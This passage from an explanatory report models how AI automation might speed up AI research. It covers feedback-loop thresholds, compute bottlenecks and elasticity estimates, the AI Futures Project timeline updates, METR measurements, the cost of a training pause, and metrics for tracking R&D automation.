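times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/0.2, or 5.

This ceiling weakens the feedback loop well before progress reaches it. Doubling AI's speed again, from 10 to 20 times, raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2, a gain of only 17%. With full automation, it would double the pace of research. If AI does a fixed share p of the work k times as fast, and k rises in proportion to efficiency, progress keeps speeding up only while

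r > 1 + k × (1 − p)/p

For p = 80%, the requirement quickly becomes hard to meet.

| AI's speed on its 80% of the work | Overall speed-up | r needed for progress to keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 26 |

The ceiling of 5 assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, where zero means no replacement is possible. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on the speed-up is

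1 / (1 − p)^(1/(1 − σ))

With p at 80%, this gives 5 when σ is 0 but about 62 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. That baseline comes from a model of the wider economy, so it is weak evidence about research inside an AI company.

The automated share of tasks can also rise, which raises the ceiling. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it already does, and it must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The second condition has its own returns figure, which must also exceed 1.

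Tadepalli estimated the returns figure using METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a returns figure of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

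In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49%. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but did not become efficient quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The estimate of how fast automation spreads also assumes that only a task's length makes it hard, but choosing a research question may stay difficult for AI even if a person can do it in an afternoon.

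A partly automated loop can also produce a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency and so can improve only by a factor of two. If AI is good mainly at improving kernels, progress will speed up until the kernels are nearly perfect, then slow down again.

### Experiment compute as a second input

Even a fully automated research staff needs chips to test its ideas. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is

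F = [0.5 × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where F is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, from people or AI. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With K fixed at 1, ten times the labor gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output, and infinite labor gives 2 times. At σ = 1, the function becomes the square root of K × L, so ten times the labor gives about 3.2 times the output, and output can grow without limit as labor increases.

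| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to the feedback loop after full automation. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough that the threshold for r stays at 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labor must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, compute limits research output, and an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

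Ho and Whitfill use σ = 1 but give compute a weight of about two thirds. In their figures for AI companies, efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Weighting the growth of the two inputs gives an r of about 0.96. Since AI labor replaces only staff, whose weight is one third, the strength of the loop falls to about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1.

### Why the estimates of σ conflict

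Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

They then measured the compute input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, rather than as total operations. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra large experiments.

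The results differ because the price of one operation fell while models grew enormously, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies nevertheless kept increasing the share of their budgets that they spent on compute. This looks like compute substituting for labor if compute is measured in operations, but like research depending on compute if it is measured in large experiments.

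We can't tell from the data which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute at every company. That fraction came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If the ratio of experiment to training compute changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

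Even the higher estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. The lower estimate stayed close to zero in most of their checks, but this stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assumed fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction.

### The time it takes to train a new model

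A company may have to train a new model with a better algorithm before the algorithm can improve the next round of research, and large training runs take months. If each run took two months and no one could shorten it, the company could complete only six rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Companies can also improve the tools around a model, or fine-tune it, without repeating the whole training run.

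In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress can still grow faster than exponentially, but without the vertical rise in the simple model. This makes the infinite entries in the table of doubling times even less realistic than they look, although the early doublings could still be fast.

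### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from September 2026 that he republished in October, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's best evidence is that AI use by OpenAI's researchers has grown much faster than their research output. Compared with the company's 2025 average, researchers recently used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relation held generally, doubling token use would increase the number of experiments by about 7%.

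The comparison probably understates AI's contribution. Token use started from a low level, and a count of experiments ignores how useful each one is.

Naam also points out that in the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish tasks unaided 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. Benchmarks suggested about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on benchmarks, but the company's agents have improved since July, and by October they finished almost half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

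In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. This is a serious problem for estimates of r, which come mostly from human researchers. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, as the similar ideas in Prime Intellect's tests suggest. If doubling the number of human researchers raises the pace of progress by 52%, while doubling the number of AI copies raises it by only 23%, r for AI research is half the human figure, and an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7.

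Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak now, but by a smaller margin. They assume r is about 1 and estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

They compare this threshold with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that range, as they reported for Mythos, the gain was about 9% per point, and the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to reach the threshold. If research only became twice as fast, the gain was 4.4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 times stronger, which is closer to Naam's estimate.

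Such averages may be out of date, because AI probably contributed little to research at the start of the period. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them write in a METR note (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

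According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence against an explosion only if the difficulty rises fast enough. In Eth and Davidson's example of accelerating progress, each doubling still takes 50% more work than the one before.

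### The reply that better research needs less compute

Supporters of a strong feedback loop answer that experiment compute is less fixed than the models above assume. If a better algorithm can train a model as capable as GPT-3 with half the compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality without buying more chips. In the production function, efficiency then multiplies both K and L. Doubling both inputs doubles output at any value of σ, so the compute bottleneck disappears and the threshold for r returns to 1.

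This step fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training run, a better algorithm lets them train a better model in each experiment but doesn't let them run more experiments. The disagreement is about whether an experiment has to match a certain level of ability or a certain amount of compute. The improvements whose value changes with scale support the second model, because small tests give misleading estimates of their value even when they use the best available algorithms.

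The other half of the reply is that good researchers get more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop a run once its result is clear, and compare that result with everything already known. These AI researchers could also spend more time on methods such as fine-tuning and prompting, which usually need less compute.

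Small experiments can already predict some results of large ones. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, if runs a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, a company can do 1,000 experiments with the compute for one full-size run. A fixed multiplier like this doesn't change the threshold. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep raising the multiplier by learning as much from ever smaller experiments.

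In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts with less than half the compute, which is some evidence that AI models could do research with less of it. But those problems were fixed and could be scored quickly, and agents in SLDBench often ran too many low-compute experiments to predict large runs well. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within three years. However, checking a proof, like checking a 3-SAT solution, takes far less compute than testing a training method.

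A company could measure the bottleneck directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of research labor, and note that using AI labor instead of extra staff would make the experiment cheaper.

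## How to put automated search into a forecast

Until a company runs such an experiment, forecasters have to assume how much AI speeds up research. Some hold the rate of algorithmic progress constant, some let it rise as AI takes over more of the work, and some ask experts for a probability.

### A constant rate

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. It uses a scaling law to calculate how much compute a model would need for its scientific writing to be hard to tell from an expert's, even after a judge has read about a full paper's worth.

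The key parameter for algorithms is a fixed yearly rate of improvement. Epoch AI started from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5-fold rate for image classifiers, with an 80% interval of 1.8 to 6. It then multiplied the logarithm of that rate by a factor to account for the difference between vision systems and transformative ones. The factor's median, from a staff poll, was about 0.66, which lowers the central rate to 1.8-fold a year. The technical appendix uses a higher starting rate, which gives 2.3-fold.

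The model also limits the total gain from better algorithms:

A = M × (1 − e^(−x/M))

Here x is the gain the fixed rate would produce without a limit, and M is the largest possible gain, with a median of about 160,000. While x is small, A is almost equal to x. At the central rates, x takes roughly 15 to 20 years to reach M, so the limit matters mainly for late dates.

With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI stressed that this was an extrapolation, not its overall view. The rate stays the same however capable AI becomes. Davidson's 2023 model includes feedback from AI to research, but its median was 14 years later. The two models differ in many other inputs, above all in how much compute they assume transformative AI requires, and those differences outweighed the feedback.

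### A rate that rises with automation

In models like Davidson's, AI does more of the research as effective compute grows. The key parameter is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing part of the work to doing all of it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a newer model of this type. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before then. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports the results as autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

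Two parameters matter most. The date of automated coding depends on how quickly AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. The time from then to superintelligence depends on how much AI's research judgment improves with each doubling of effective compute. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, estimated the research speed-up from AI at that time to be a factor of only about 1.1.

The forecasts soon moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three had these forecasts for the same milestone:

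| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three used the same model and evidence, but their median dates span more than two years and their 90% dates span four decades. Parameter choices therefore matter at least as much as the equations.

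Lifland and colleagues also offered a much simpler calculation. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding, U the factor at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The time remaining is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. With these values, the speed-up has to double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these values.

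| Change | Time from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| The speed-up doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| The current speed-up is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| An automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for an unusually strong model. The 1.2 figure is the top of the range in METR's newer trial with developers, and that trial probably understates the benefit. Using a survey instead of a trial therefore moves the date by a year or more.

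### Expert judgment

In 2025 METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

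The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

The participants then repeated the forecast under several assumptions. If AI systems outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

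These probabilities are low partly because the event is extreme. If compute kept growing at its old rate and algorithmic progress had been 3-fold a year, that progress would have to be about 5.6 times as fast as before to triple the growth rate of effective compute. The two years would also have to begin by January 2027. If effective compute grew at twice the old rate in the first year, it would have to grow at four times the old rate in the second. A forecaster can therefore give the tripling a low probability and still expect AI to speed up research a great deal.

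METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The forecasts also predate all the company measurements of 2026.

| Forecast | Key parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | A fixed yearly gain of about 1.8 to 2.3 times | Transformative AI: median 2029 |
| Davidson's model | The extra effective compute between partial and full automation | Transformative AI: median 2043, or 2030 with later growth rates |
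| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | How quickly AI's coding ability and research judgment improve | Automated coding in the 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| METR's pilot study | The judged probability of a tripling before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

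The new forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

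They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
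| Keep only runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. The last method is also sensitive to small changes. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

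Filtering the runs this way treats 1.7 as if it were known exactly. Suppose the prior chance of a speed-up that large was 4%, and that METR would report such a figure half the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that the speed-up is real would then be 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.096), or 17%. The 4% could be too low, and Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have updated months earlier on what the companies were already saying. But if the prior was wrong, something in the model was wrong too, and the forecasters say they could not reach strong conclusions about what.

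Others draw weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that METR's result might reflect a one-time jump, benchmarks near their maximum scores, training aimed at the tests, or a shift of compute to reinforcement learning.

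Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real work. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's benchmark. This argument is weaker against the November update, which relies mainly on how fast models improve rather than on how long a task they can finish.

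The group's record gives some support to both sides. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet they calculate that the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, since AI can speed up research earlier than the scenario predicted while abilities arrive later.

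### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

Models of this kind can also produce surprisingly small estimates of how long a pause would delay dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

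The estimate is small because research continues during the delay. Staff and existing models keep finding improvements, and the postponed run can use them when it starts. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers. In a simplified version of the calculation, if that model would have made research 6% faster for those six weeks, the company loses 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days of research.

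By the same modelling, if the company kept every new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These waiting periods have a larger effect because they delay every round of the feedback loop.

The two-to-three-day figure therefore assumes that large training runs are not the constraint on research. If researchers can discover or confirm some improvements only in a full-size run, postponing the run postpones those improvements too. If every improvement depended on the run, postponing it would set research back the full six weeks.

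### Converting one kind of speed-up into another

Forecasters need to keep the pace of algorithmic progress separate from the pace of progress as a whole. Let c be the yearly doublings of training compute, a the yearly doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and s the new pace of algorithmic progress divided by the old one. With compute growth unchanged, effective compute grows

T = (c + s × a) / (c + a)

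times as fast as before. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, c is 2.04 and a is 1.58. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress (s = 2) gives T = 5.21/3.62 = 1.44. Total growth rises by 44%, not 100%.

Rearranging the formula gives the algorithmic pace implied by an observed acceleration:

s = T + (T − 1) × c/a

For the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, s is 1.9 + 0.9 × 2.04/1.58, or about 3.1. If algorithms had already been improving 10-fold a year, a would be 3.32 and s would be only about 2.5.

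These results depend on four assumptions. Compute must keep growing at its old rate. The index of ability must rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so that a slope 1.9 times as steep means 1.9 times as many doublings. The estimate of the old rate of algorithmic progress must be right. Progress from compute and progress from algorithms must add together, although some methods give larger gains with more compute.

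Finding the gain in researcher productivity takes another conversion. By the formula above and Kwa's relation between productivity and research speed, the AI Futures Project's overall figure of 1.7 would require algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast and researchers about 5.6 times as productive. Reading 1.7 as the productivity gain would greatly understate how much more productive researchers must be.

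### Errors to avoid

Recent trends already include some of AI's help, so it is easy to count that help twice. Suppose efficiency improved 10-fold in a year when AI was already making research 1.5 times as fast. People alone would have managed 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6-fold. If AI's speed-up then rises to 2.2 times, the new yearly rate is 4.6^2.2, or about 29-fold. Applying the full 2.2-times speed-up to the measured trend would instead give 10^2.2, or 158-fold.

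A forecaster can also mistake a one-time gain for a lasting rate of improvement. An agent can correct each oversight in the code only once, so its early gains may not repeat. Karpathy's autoresearch cut training time by 11% in two days, and repeating that cut every two days for a year would make training more than a billion times faster.

Gains from small experiments need a discount. For example, a search might find improvements that multiply to a tenfold gain. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, combined improvements kept between 22% and 67% of their expected gain on a log scale. If the remaining advantage then shrinks in large models as much as that of the best optimizers did, from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold, 28% of it is left on the log scale, and the tenfold gain becomes 1.2- to 1.5-fold. The advantage of some methods grows with scale instead, so a forecaster should use a range of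 discounts that includes no discount.

Activity is a poor measure of research output, because code, tokens and experiments can all multiply while research speeds up only slightly. The time a task takes has also become harder to interpret. METR found in its work on developer productivity that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so a developer might take longer over each task and still finish more of them in a day.

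### A forecast with weighted scenarios

Since nobody knows whether the current acceleration will fade, last or grow, a single growth rate hides the main uncertainty. A forecaster can instead proceed as follows:

1. Choose an old rate of algorithmic progress from a period with little help from AI.
2. Write down several scenarios for how the pace changes.
3. Give each scenario a weight.
4. Calculate the result of each, then vary its inputs over their plausible ranges.
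5. Decide in advance which observations would change the weights.

The following example covers the two years from January 2027. The old rate of algorithmic improvement was 3-fold a year, and compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year. In the third scenario, algorithms improve at double the old pace, which roughly matches METR's estimate of a 1.4-fold overall acceleration for all developers. In the fourth, the pace starts at double the old one and doubles again each year. The weights are illustrative.

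| Scenario for algorithms | Weight | Algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | Progress, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems reduce the pace to 0.8 times the old one | 15% | 6 times | 100 times | 1.8 |
| A one-time fivefold gain, then the old pace | 20% | 45 times | 760 times | 2.6 |
| Twice the old pace | 40% | 81 times | 1,400 times | 2.9 |
| Twice the old pace, doubling each year | 25% | 13,000 times | 230,000 times | 4.9 |

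The weighted average of the last column is 3.2 years of progress in two years, about 60% more than a constant trend gives. Averaging the growth in effective compute instead would give 57,000-fold, although three of the four scenarios stay below 1,500-fold. The fastest scenario accounts for almost all of that average, so a forecaster should average the logarithms or report the whole distribution.

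The next table varies the inputs of the third scenario.

| Change | Progress in two years, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| Compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold | 2.3 |
| Algorithmic pace is 1.5 times the old one | 2.4 |
| Algorithmic pace is 3 times the old one | 3.8 |
| The old algorithmic rate was 10-fold a year | 3.2 |

Slower compute growth would cancel about two thirds of the benefit from doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. It could also slow the search by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but this calculation doesn't include that effect.

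The result is a pace of progress as well as a date for full automation. The pace matters because research can speed up a great deal while people still do part of it. METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that possibility.

### Indicators that would change the weights

Suppose the forecaster checks in mid-2027 whether overall progress is at least a quarter faster than in January, as it would be in the fourth scenario. The second column below gives a guess at how likely that speedup is under each scenario. To get the new weights if the speedup has happened, the forecaster multiplies each guess by the scenario's original weight and rescales the results so that they add to 100%.

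| Scenario | Chance of seeing faster progress | New weight if seen | New weight if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | 5% | 2% | 22% |
| One-time gain | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| Twice the old pace | 15% | 17% | 52% |
| Pace doubling each year | 80% | 58% | 8% |

Seeing faster progress would more than double the weight a forecast gives to a rising pace. It would also slightly raise the weight on a one-time gain, because the two look the same at first.

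A capability index can't show why progress has changed, so forecasters also need evidence from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this purpose, some of which concern human oversight. The table lists the metrics most useful for forecasting the pace of research.

| Metric | Sign of growing automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
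| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | It falls faster for a sustained period | Doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger runs |
| Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks | AI alone does as well as a mixed team | Expensive, and the tasks may be unlike real research |
| Use of AI in major decisions, such as which training run to launch | Staff adopt its recommendations with few changes | Depends on subjective reports |
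| Researchers' time | They spend less of it on experiments and more on directing and checking AI | Time spent doesn't measure the quality of the results |
| Division of compute | More goes to running AI inside the company | Companies must first classify how they use it |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises relative to spending on staff | Chip prices and wages also affect it |
| Number of researchers | It falls while progress continues | It may rise until automation is nearly complete |

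Compute efficiency is the most direct of these because it measures algorithmic progress. It would be most informative if companies measured it at several scales and reported whether improvements from automated search still helped in the largest runs. The use of AI in major decisions is relevant to the skeptics' argument that judgment limits the speed of research. If agents began to choose which ideas deserved an expensive test, and chose well, a forecaster should put much more weight on a rising pace.

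The other metrics mainly measure how far automation has spread, so they should change the weights less. They are more useful together than alone. For example, a growing share of compute for internal AI use might just mean that researchers are running more agents with little benefit. If compute efficiency also improved faster, that explanation would be less likely.

Companies consider much of this information commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and some uses of compute from public sources.

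The twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is another indicator. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. This test is more informative than a count of code or experiments because it includes a fixed baseline and a cause. But because an expectation is enough, a company can meet it before its measured rate of progress has doubled. Before changing any weights, a forecaster should check whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it.
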